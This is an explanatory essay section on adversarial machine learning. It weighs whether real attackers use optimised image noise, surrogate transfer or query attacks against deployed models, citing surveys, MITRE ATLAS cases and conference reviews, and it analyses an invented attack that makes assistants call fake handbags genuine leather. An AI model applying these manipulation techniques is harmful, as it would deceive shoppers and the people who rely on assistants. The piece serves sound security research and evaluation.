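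## Do real attackers use optimised noise when simpler means exist?

An attack can work, and even pay, without anyone using it, because attackers compare it with everything else they could do. A phisher can blur a logo, a fraudster can put on a wig, and a seller can write "Choose this product" across a photo. Suppose success is worth G, noise succeeds with probability $p_n$ and costs $k_n$ to prepare, and a simpler trick succeeds with probability $p_s$ and costs $k_s$. If a failed attempt costs nothing further, noise is the better choice only when

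$$(p_n - p_s)\,G > k_n - k_s$$

In Seip and Hein's tests on open models, noise succeeded about 48 percentage points more often than the written instruction, so it is worth using if the extra effort is less than about 48% of the value of a successful attack. On closed models, their noise had almost no effect, so even a little extra effort would not be worthwhile.

Computing time is only a small part of $k_n$, since one photo takes minutes. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) quotes Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who says that the optimisation is cheap and that the expensive part is building a tool that produces many different attacks without leaving a recognisable signature.

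### What phishers, spammers and contestants did

Apruzzese and colleagues got the idea for their paper at a research seminar in July 2022, where people from industry kept saying that "real attackers guess". They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradients. They then obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector uses deep learning. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 pages. The vast majority of these were unlike anything in its training data. In a small subset of the rest, the team found tricks that phishers have used for decades.

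PromptRiskDB's *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System* counts the tricks in what appears to be the same case. The most common were changing the style of the impersonated company's name (25 times), blurring the logo (23), cropping (20) and leaving the name out (16). All the counts total 147, so if they describe the 100 screenshots the team released, many pages combined several tricks. The changes fooled the model that compares pages visually, but other parts of the detection system still caught the sites.

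This sample would miss the most effective noise. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector of this kind, probably the same one, that measures how closely a page resembles the websites of known brands. The detector blocks the page if it is confident that the page imitates one of them, lets it through if its confidence is low, and sends it to a human analyst if its confidence is in between. The 9,000 samples came from that middle band. Well-optimised noise would push the confidence into the low band, so the sample could reveal only noise that lowered the confidence enough to avoid blocking but not enough to avoid review.

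The paper's account of spam detection at Facebook explains why fooling one model may not be enough. The system has four layers, each mixing machine learning with other techniques. The top layers block attacks that depend on volume, such as sending thousands of slightly different messages to see which get through. Deep learning is most useful in the bottom layer, which few events reach. The system also delays its response, so spammers may never learn which of their changes mattered, or that a model was involved.

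The third case study is a 2021 contest in which teams altered phishing pages to evade detectors they could not inspect, using as few queries as possible. According to CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track*, four teams reached the maximum score of 70, with 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The organisers had needed about 5,000, though their testers knew something about the system's internals. Another team sent 110,222 queries and scored 3. The teams in first and third place relied only on their knowledge of phishing and web pages. Of the leading teams, the winners submitted last and the third-placed team first, so an attack that saves queries can take a lot of working time.

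Research papers rarely measure that time. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning among the 1,549 that the four leading security conferences accepted from 2019 to 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human labour. So the right-hand side of the inequality above is mostly guesswork.

The title "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" is stronger than the paper's conclusion. On whether real attackers compute gradients, Apruzzese and colleagues write, "We cannot prove it (yet)." They have good evidence that simple tricks work against commercial systems, but much weaker evidence that attackers use nothing else. Later papers that cite them for the absence of gradient-based attacks add no independent evidence.

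Attackers can also optimise without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes to a file and keeps the best, instead of using a gradient to find promising ones. Someone who did this to a photo would also be making adversarial noise, though they would need many more attempts than with a gradient.

### Who can reach the model?

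*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports an anonymous survey that asked people who build AI systems what outsiders can do with those systems. The 43 questions covered each respondent's background, one of their AI projects, and security. Between April and July 2023, 271 practitioners took part, and 201 of them answered every question.

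Only 4.1% of respondents, about 11 people, said that outsiders could both see the model and send it inputs, as a white-box attack requires. The share who said outsiders could send inputs, whether or not they could see the model, was 34.6%. The table compares the number of queries respondents said an outsider could send with the minimum number that 11 published black-box attacks needed.

| Number of queries | Published attacks needing this many | Respondents allowing this many |
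|---|---|---|
| None | – | 37% |
| Fewer than 100 | 2 | 16% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 5% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 7% |
| More than 100,000 | – | 1% |
| Unlimited | – | 16% |

(The remaining 19% gave no answer.) Most of the attacks fall in a range of access that companies rarely choose, since they tend to allow either very limited or unlimited access. Grosse and colleagues conclude that research is often too generous to the attacker, but that every type of attack they considered is possible against some real systems.

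The results are less discouraging for transfer attacks, which don't require the victim model's outputs while the attacker computes the noise. Almost 40% of respondents let outsiders submit inputs, and Grosse and colleagues call for more research on transfer for this reason. 48% also said they take models from third parties and train them further. If the original model is public, an attacker can compute noise on a model closely related to the victim, and in Seip and Hein's tests noise often still worked after that kind of further training.

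The survey provides little evidence about commercial assistants. Grosse and colleagues excluded people who worked only with services like ChatGPT, and just over half of the respondents' systems took inputs of at most 1,000 values, far fewer than even a small colour photo contains. The typical system in the survey was a company's own model for its own data. An assistant that accepts photos from any customer belongs with the minority of systems that outsiders can query freely.

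### Why network traffic is harder to alter than a photo

A network intrusion detection system watches traffic and raises an alarm when the traffic looks like an attack. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) describes what an attacker would have to do to evade one with optimised changes to the traffic.

The detector classifies a list of features that software extracts from each connection, such as the length of the largest packet. An attacker can easily compute a list that the detector would misclassify, but cannot submit it directly. They have to change the packets so that the software produces that list, and each change affects several features at once. Making the largest packet longer, for example, also raises the average length and the total amount of data. The altered traffic must still carry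 out the intrusion, and the changes must survive any processing between the network and the detector.

Outsiders also cannot see the detector's verdicts, so they cannot use attacks that learn from them. They can either transfer an attack from a surrogate trained on similar data or make blind changes without any model. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) describes blind changes as the most practical attack because they are so easy to make, although elShehaby and Matrawy warn that such changes give inconsistent results.

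A prepared attack can also become less effective when the detector it was tuned to is retrained. Operators may retrain regularly on recent data because normal traffic changes over time. In experiments by elShehaby and Matrawy, continuous retraining made gradient-based attacks less effective even though the new training data contained no adversarial examples.

Most of this does not apply to the seller's backpack photo. The seller can change almost any pixel slightly without spoiling the picture, and can ask an assistant what it sees. The noise can still become outdated, though, because a listing that stays online for a year may outlast the model the noise was meant for. M-Attack worked far less often on GPT-5.4 than on GPT-4o.

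### Incidents and exercises

The most detailed public catalogue of attacks on AI systems is *ATLAS* (2026), from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. It gives each technique a maturity rating. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) write in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that these ratings help defenders tell emerging threats from mature ones. MITRE rates optimisation with full access to the model, optimisation through queries and transfer from a surrogate model as "Demonstrated", and changing an input by hand as "Realized".

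Four of the catalogue's cases show who has used optimised perturbations on working systems:

- A red team, which attacks a system to test its defences, entered a network with a valid account, copied the model and its data, and prepared adversarial inputs offline.
- Another red team built software that kept altering an image until the model misread it, with changes too faint for people to notice.
- A team computed a pattern on a surrogate, printed it, and made a commercial face identification service give chosen wrong identities.
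- Researchers used a surrogate to alter malware files, most of which then evaded the antivirus company Kaspersky's detector.

None of them was a criminal. The last two also show that attacks can transfer to deployed systems outside the laboratory, including attacks aimed at a chosen output.

The fraud cases involve cruder methods. One man photographed himself in wigs, obtained fake driving licences with stolen identities, and uploaded them with matching selfies to claim unemployment benefits. The identity service ID.me correctly matched his face to the photo on the licence, and some of the claims went ahead.

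Descriptions of such cases can wrongly suggest optimised noise. A MITRE fact sheet attributes losses of over $77 million at a foreign tax authority to "an adversarial attack on a facial recognition system". This is probably the same case that *Case Studies Page*, an early list of MITRE's cases, calls a "Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System". If so, the criminals interfered with the camera instead of computing noise. The audio frauds in ATLAS likewise relied on cloned voices that deceived people, rather than on optimised noise.

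Many real attackers don't attack the model itself. ATLAS records intruders who used exposed computing clusters for at least seven months, and others who used stolen passwords to run language models at customers' expense. In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied messages that had passed every security layer at five companies over ten months. To analyse the messages, they had to build software that overcomes cloaking, in which a site hides its real content from automated scanners.

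None of these records confirms malicious use of optimised image or audio noise. But the ratings do not clearly show that attackers use plain text more. MITRE rates instructions that users type into a chatbot as "Realized", but rates instructions hidden in a web page or document only as "Demonstrated", the same as optimised noise. For a seller trying to influence a shopper's assistant, the relevant comparison is between optimised noise and hidden instructions.

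### How much does the silence prove?

A catalogue can only include attacks that someone noticed, understood and reported. If this happens to each attack independently with probability d, the chance that n attacks produce no report is

$$(1-d)^n$$

If d is one half, the chance that five attacks all go unreported is 3%. If d is 1%, the chance that fifty attacks all go unreported is 61%, and it takes about 300 attacks for that chance to fall to 5%. These values of d are invented, but they show why the lack of reports is strong evidence against widespread use and only weak evidence against occasional use.

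For faint noise, d is probably low. Unlike a blurred logo, which an analyst can see, the altered photo looks ordinary, and the wrong answer it causes looks like one of the model's usual mistakes. To confirm an attack, someone has to suspect the picture and then test it or find the original. Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners how detectable attacks are, but the answers were too uninformative to use. Apruzzese and colleagues call for forensic methods that could identify adversarial examples after the fact.

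Much of the evidence also comes from settings where visible tricks are good enough. A phishing page has to get past a detector and then deceive a person. Draganovic and colleagues showed 126 people real phishing pages that had evaded a commercial detector, without telling them the study was about phishing. Some pages deceived most participants, even IT experts, but most participants easily recognised other pages as phishing. A phisher who blurs a logo therefore loses some victims, but can make up for this by sending more messages.

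Visible tricks are much less useful when people look at a photo themselves and ask an assistant about it, because a sticker or a written instruction would give the attack away. In that setting $p_s$ is close to zero for any change that readers can see, so noise has an advantage that it lacks in phishing. The main alternative to noise is then an ordinary lie or a deepfake, which has to deceive only the reader. Criminals already use deepfakes, and ATLAS lists a case in which a fake chief financial officer reportedly cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million.

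## How do reviewers judge whether such an attack matters in practice?

When researchers review a conference paper on a new attack, they can ask whether the attack would work outside the laboratory. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, published its 2020 reviews alongside the papers. Because the proceedings contain only accepted papers, these reviews show which objections did not prevent acceptance, but not which ones led to rejection.

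Two of the 2020 papers describe attacks that start from noise computed on a surrogate model, and they received seven reviews between them. In four of the reviews, the reviewer questions what the attacker has access to, the choice of tests or the realism of the setting. No reviewer objects to optimising noise for one target, and one complains that the authors had not done so. Seven reviews are far too few to show what researchers in the field think.

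### Seven reviews from 2020

*Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack* (2020) describes a targeted transfer attack that uses several of the surrogate's intermediate layers at once. The attacker first trains small auxiliary models to estimate an image's class from each layer's features, which requires training data as well as the surrogate.

The first reviewer thought this made the comparison unfair, because the rival attacks used only a finished surrogate and some of the improvement might come from the extra data. This mattered most when the surrogate and the victim had learned from the same dataset. The authors had also tested models with different training data, but the labels still largely overlapped, so the reviewer asked for a harder case with no shared labels or very little data. After reading the authors' reply, the reviewer wrote, "I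 generally agree with the author's response about my concerns."

The other two reviewers did not dispute the attack's realism, and one praised the experiments for covering many practical conditions. According to the NeurIPS meta-review, the reply satisfied the reviewers, and they agreed to recommend acceptance. The meta-review does not include the argument that persuaded them, so the acceptance is not evidence that they considered the attack practical. A year later, Inkawhich and colleagues published tests without shared labels, in which success depended heavily on which class stood in for the target.

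The other paper, *Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback* (2020), combines surrogate noise with queries. If the noise fails, the attacker sends further versions to the victim model and uses its outputs both to improve them and to retrain the surrogate. The submitted version tested only untargeted attacks. One reviewer called this a clear weakness because a targeted attack is "arguably more meaningful in real world settings". The authors added targeted results in their reply, and another reviewer agreed that these strengthened the evaluation.

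That second reviewer had raised the most detailed objections to the set-up. Researchers usually use a surrogate model trained on the same dataset as the victim, often with similar settings. Someone attacking a real system, such as one that detects advertisements, might have no such model. The reviewer accepted that the usual set-up can produce insights, but wanted the paper to state how much it simplifies real attacks.

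The reviewer also doubted the value of retraining the surrogate, because it helps only if the attacker wants to attack many images at once, such as the 1,000 in the experiments. The authors pointed to results in which retraining reduced the number of queries, but this did not answer the objection. The reviewer kept a score of 4 out of 10, though their main complaint was that combining two known attacks taught readers little. Another reviewer had objected that the tests limited only the overall size of the noise, whereas most papers limit the change to each pixel. That reviewer raised their score to 6 after the authors replied. NeurIPS accepted the paper.

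Both objections hold for some attackers but not others. Surrogates may be scarce for an advertisement detector, but public image encoders work well as surrogates for attacking commercial assistants. A method that needs 1,000 pictures is useless to a seller with one product photo, but it might be useful to someone who regularly uploads forbidden pictures past a content filter.

The 2020 review form had headings for strengths, weaknesses, correctness, clarity, relation to prior work and reproducibility, but none for the threat model or practical relevance, so reviewers had to raise those points on their own initiative. The conference's programme chairs did ask about consequences in one case, in a note on *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs* (2020). They required the final version to discuss possible harms and mitigations, and to explain whether describing a new attack without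 a defence carries risks. They did not ask for evidence that the attack works on a deployed system.

Security conferences do not seem to demand such evidence consistently either. Hardly any of the accepted papers that Apruzzese and colleagues examined gave an attack's cost in money, so the conferences evidently did not require a cost estimate.

### Security or science?

Reviewers can disagree about an attack because they disagree about the paper's purpose. In *Position*, the conference version of their 2025 paper, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) name two valid reasons for research on adversarial attacks: to study real security vulnerabilities and to advance scientific understanding. They want every paper to state its reason and reviewers to judge it by that reason.

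A security paper may study a vaguely defined problem if the potential harm is clear and immediate. Zhang and colleagues' work on laundering AI authority is an example. No formula defines when a model has mistaken an acne drug for a prenatal supplement, but the danger to a pregnant user is obvious.

Rando and colleagues recommend that scientific papers study a narrower, formally defined problem, such as resisting noise that changes no pixel by more than 8 of 255 levels. Real attackers don't have to respect that limit. Resisting such noise is necessary but not sufficient for robustness, and after a decade of work researchers still can't reliably build models that do it. Rando and colleagues argue that if researchers can't make progress on well-defined problems, they have little hope of solving vaguer ones.

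Under this standard, "no attacker could do this" is a serious objection to a security paper but may be irrelevant to a scientific one. However, the standard is a proposal by four researchers, and many papers give both security and scientific reasons for their work. *Robust Adversarial Attacks Against Unknown Disturbances via Inverse Gradient Sample* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) opens with the practical argument that white-box access "rarely holds in practice", and that a genuinely threatening adversarial example must transfer, escape detection and survive disturbances such as compression or rotation. Its main comparison of attacks under disturbances then uses ImageNet classifiers. After JPEG compression, a basic attack had a success rate of 2.1% on VGG-19, and a momentum attack had 62.5%. These figures help explain which noise survives compression, but a security claim about a particular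 service would need a test on that service.

### The case for white-box tests

In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) defend testing with access to a model's weights, which critics of targeted attacks find unrealistic. They argue that these white-box tests measure robustness most accurately because an attacker with the weights can mount the strongest attacks. They also cite Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even if outsiders know how it works.

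They define robustness by the worst change that an attacker could cause. If C(x) is the set of allowed versions of an input x, and d measures how much the output changes, the worst case is

$$D^*(x) = \max_{\tilde{x} \in C(x)} d\big(f(x),\, f(\tilde{x})\big)$$

Nobody can compute the worst case exactly for most models of practical interest. An attack finds one harmful version, so the worst case is at least that bad. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no allowed version does more than a certain amount of damage, so it sets an upper limit on the worst case.

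The same reasoning applies to a targeted attack. Let s* be the share of pictures for which some allowed noise would make the model give the chosen output. Then

$$s_{\text{attack}} \;\le\; s^* \;\le\; s_{\text{certificate}}$$

If a white-box attack succeeds on 90% of pictures, s* is at least 90% for that model. A 3% success rate with noise from a surrogate only shows that s* is at least 3% for the victim, which is almost no evidence of how robust the victim is. Most certificates do not scale to large datasets, and the gap between the two bounds is wide, so evaluators depend mainly on attacks.

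A weak attack makes a model look robust, and Schwinn and colleagues describe checks that once exposed this problem in image research. An attack's success rate should rise with more computing time and reach 100% when the noise has no limit, because the attacker can then replace the picture. The white-box attacks in Paredes La Torre's mock shop would have failed a similar check, because noise made using a surrogate model worked better.

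The checks are harder to apply to text attacks on language models, because an attacker cannot adjust separate tokens in tiny steps. Automated text attacks often fail even on undefended models, and human experts still find better ones. White-box tests with images should be more reliable, because pixels can be adjusted in small steps.

Schwinn and colleagues also want academic researchers to prioritize reproducible work on open models over record success rates on proprietary ones. Like Rando and colleagues, they worry that companies update their models without notice. Even a correct success rate measured on a commercial assistant may be impossible to check a year later. The judge that scores the replies is often a proprietary model too, and it may also change.

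This preference for measurable goals creates a difficulty for targeted attacks, because exact phrases are the easiest target to measure but matter least against most deployed assistants. A few lines of code can check whether a reply contains an exact phrase, but such phrases rarely transfer to closed models. Concepts often do transfer, but deciding whether a caption conveys one takes a person or a judge model, and Schwinn and colleagues cite tests in which such judges were often only slightly more accurate than guessing. Short wording that a model reads from a picture, which *Omni-Attack* tested, comes closest to being both measurable and transferable.

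The two position papers are compatible, and Schwinn and colleagues cite the other paper as support. They accept that someone should assess the complete risk, but don't expect every paper to do so. Their advice mainly concerns scientific papers, so a company that wants to know whether strangers can fool its assistant still has to test that assistant.

### Unequal comparisons between attacks

Attack papers usually justify a new method by showing that it beats older ones. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), examined 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and found that many of these comparisons were misleading. They sorted the attacks by four assumptions:

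- whether the attacker can query the victim before the final attempt
- whether the victim returns only a label, scores for a few labels or scores for all of them
- how closely the attacker's data resembles the victim's training data
- whether the attacker has enough data to train a useful model

Most attacks fall into a few of the possible combinations of assumptions about the attacker. None assumes that the attacker has plenty of data that resembles the victim's only partly or not at all, although Suya and colleagues think partial resemblance may be the most realistic case. Commercial services often return scores for only a few labels, but only one attack had been designed for this. Suya and colleagues built a better one, but an older attack that ignores the scores still mostly outperformed it.

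Comparisons also often give the new attack more information than its rivals. ODS-RGF used four surrogates to reduce queries, and its developers compared it with Square Attack, which used none. Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same surrogates in the simplest way, by first trying noise computed on the surrogates and then running Square Attack only on the pictures for which this failed.

| Attack | Success | Average queries |
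|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, no surrogates | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF, four surrogates | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Square Attack after surrogate noise | 100% | 117 |

One of the NeurIPS reviewers had made a similar point about the paper that combined surrogate noise with queries. If surrogate noise works at once on a share p of pictures, and the others need q queries on average, the overall average is

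$$p + (1-p)\,q$$

The reviewer gave 68.6% as an example of p. If q is 1,000, the average is about 315 queries, even though the query method has not improved. The same formula would give the drop from 2,317 queries to 117 if surrogate noise alone had worked on about 95% of the pictures and the rest were of average difficulty.

Papers usually compare attacks that use no queries by running each for the same number of rounds, which favours methods with slow, elaborate rounds. Attackers care about how much success they can get in the time available, so Suya and colleagues gave each targeted attack 30 minutes per batch of pictures. MIDI-FGSM's success rate rose from below 20% to nearly 80% when it ran for long enough, and it got there before a slower attack finished the conventional 40 rounds. MIDI-FGSM did slightly worse than an attack called SMI-FGSM after equal numbers of rounds, but it did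 better when both had the same time because its rounds took about half as long.

An attacker also has to decide when to stop. In these tests, the noise worked on the surrogate for nearly every picture almost immediately, but success on the victim kept rising long afterwards. Someone who stopped as soon as the surrogate predicted the target would report near-perfect white-box success and poor transfer, and might wrongly attribute the latter to the target. More rounds do not always help, though. In an untargeted test on an adversarially trained victim, success peaked after about ten rounds, although the loss on the surrogate kept changing. Suya and colleagues found no reliable signal on the surrogate for when to stop.

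They also recommend harder tests. With enough noise, almost every untargeted attack on an undefended classifier succeeds nearly 100% of the time, so the results cannot show which method is better. Halving the noise budget to 8 levels lowered the success rate of some attacks below 60%. Targeted attacks also showed clearer differences between methods, so they are worth including even in a paper that makes no claim about real attackers.

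### Questions for an invented submission

Suppose a submission describes noise for photos of handbags. Its target is the phrase "certified genuine leather" in the model's reply. On an open vision-language model whose weights the authors used, the attack succeeds for 90 of 100 photos. On a closed commercial assistant, it succeeds for 3. A fair reviewer could ask five questions about it:

1. Did the authors fix the target beforehand? If they counted a success whenever any of ten phrases appeared, a rate of 3% could mean only 0.3% for each phrase.
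2. Were the victim and the inputs unseen? Authors who choose their settings by testing on the commercial assistant have used access that a pure transfer attacker would lack. New photos are necessary only if the paper claims that the same noise can be reused, but new user questions are necessary if the attacker doesn't write the prompt.
3. Does the metric count delivery of the target, and not merely a changed reply? The authors should also submit the photos without noise, because an assistant that already calls two of the bags genuine leather leaves at most one success for the noise to explain.
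4. Is there a simpler baseline? Rival attacks should get the same surrogates and the same computing time, and a security paper should also try a visible label or a false product description.
5. Does the claim match the threat model? The 90% applies to an attacker who has the victim's weights, and the 3% to one who does not.

Now suppose the security claim is that dishonest sellers can get commercial assistants to vouch for fake leather. The target is reasonable, since a seller knows in advance what the assistant should say. But the 90% is irrelevant to this claim, and the only evidence for it is three of the 100 photos. If those 100 are a random sample, the true success rate could plausibly be between about 0.6% and 8.5%.

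An attack that succeeds 3% of the time can still pay off on average if each failure costs the seller less than about 3% of the gain from a success. It also matters whether the same three photos work every time. If they do, a seller who can test 100 photos privately will find them and can then rely on them. If instead every photo has a 3% chance on each attempt, a seller needs about 23 attempts for an even chance of at least one success, and the next shopper who asks will probably get a correct answer. Submitting each successful photo another 20 times would help distinguish the two cases.

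The product description may be the bigger problem for the claim. A seller can type "certified genuine leather" into the listing for free, and if assistants repeat it more than 3% of the time, the noise has no advantage. A reviewer could reasonably ask the authors to replace the claim about commercial assistants with one about shopping tools that run the open model. The 90% figure would then be relevant, if the authors tested such a tool with its own prompts and image processing. Rare successes deserve more weight when each one does serious damage. Rando and colleagues warn about this as models become more capable, and a 3% chance of triggering a bank transfer would be alarming.

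If a paper instead makes the scientific claim that exact phrases transfer less well than concepts, it doesn't need to show that a seller would use the attack, or to compare the attack with the visible label and the product description. Several open models that weren't used in the optimisation would be better targets than the commercial assistant, because other researchers can't inspect the assistant or be sure of testing the same version later.

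The 90% shows that the optimisation worked on the surrogate, so the 3% reflects a failure to transfer, but this does not show that the phrase caused the failure. The authors may have stopped too early, used a weak loss or relied on a single surrogate. In earlier research, each of these made transfer look harder than it was. The authors could test their explanation by repeating the attack with the concept of leather and with phrases of different lengths as targets, keeping the photos, models, noise budget and computing time the same. If the concept transferred for 60% of photos and success fell steadily as the phrase grew longer, the low rate for the full phrase would be the paper's main finding. Without that comparison, the submission would add little to what Bailey and colleagues found about exact phrases in 2023.
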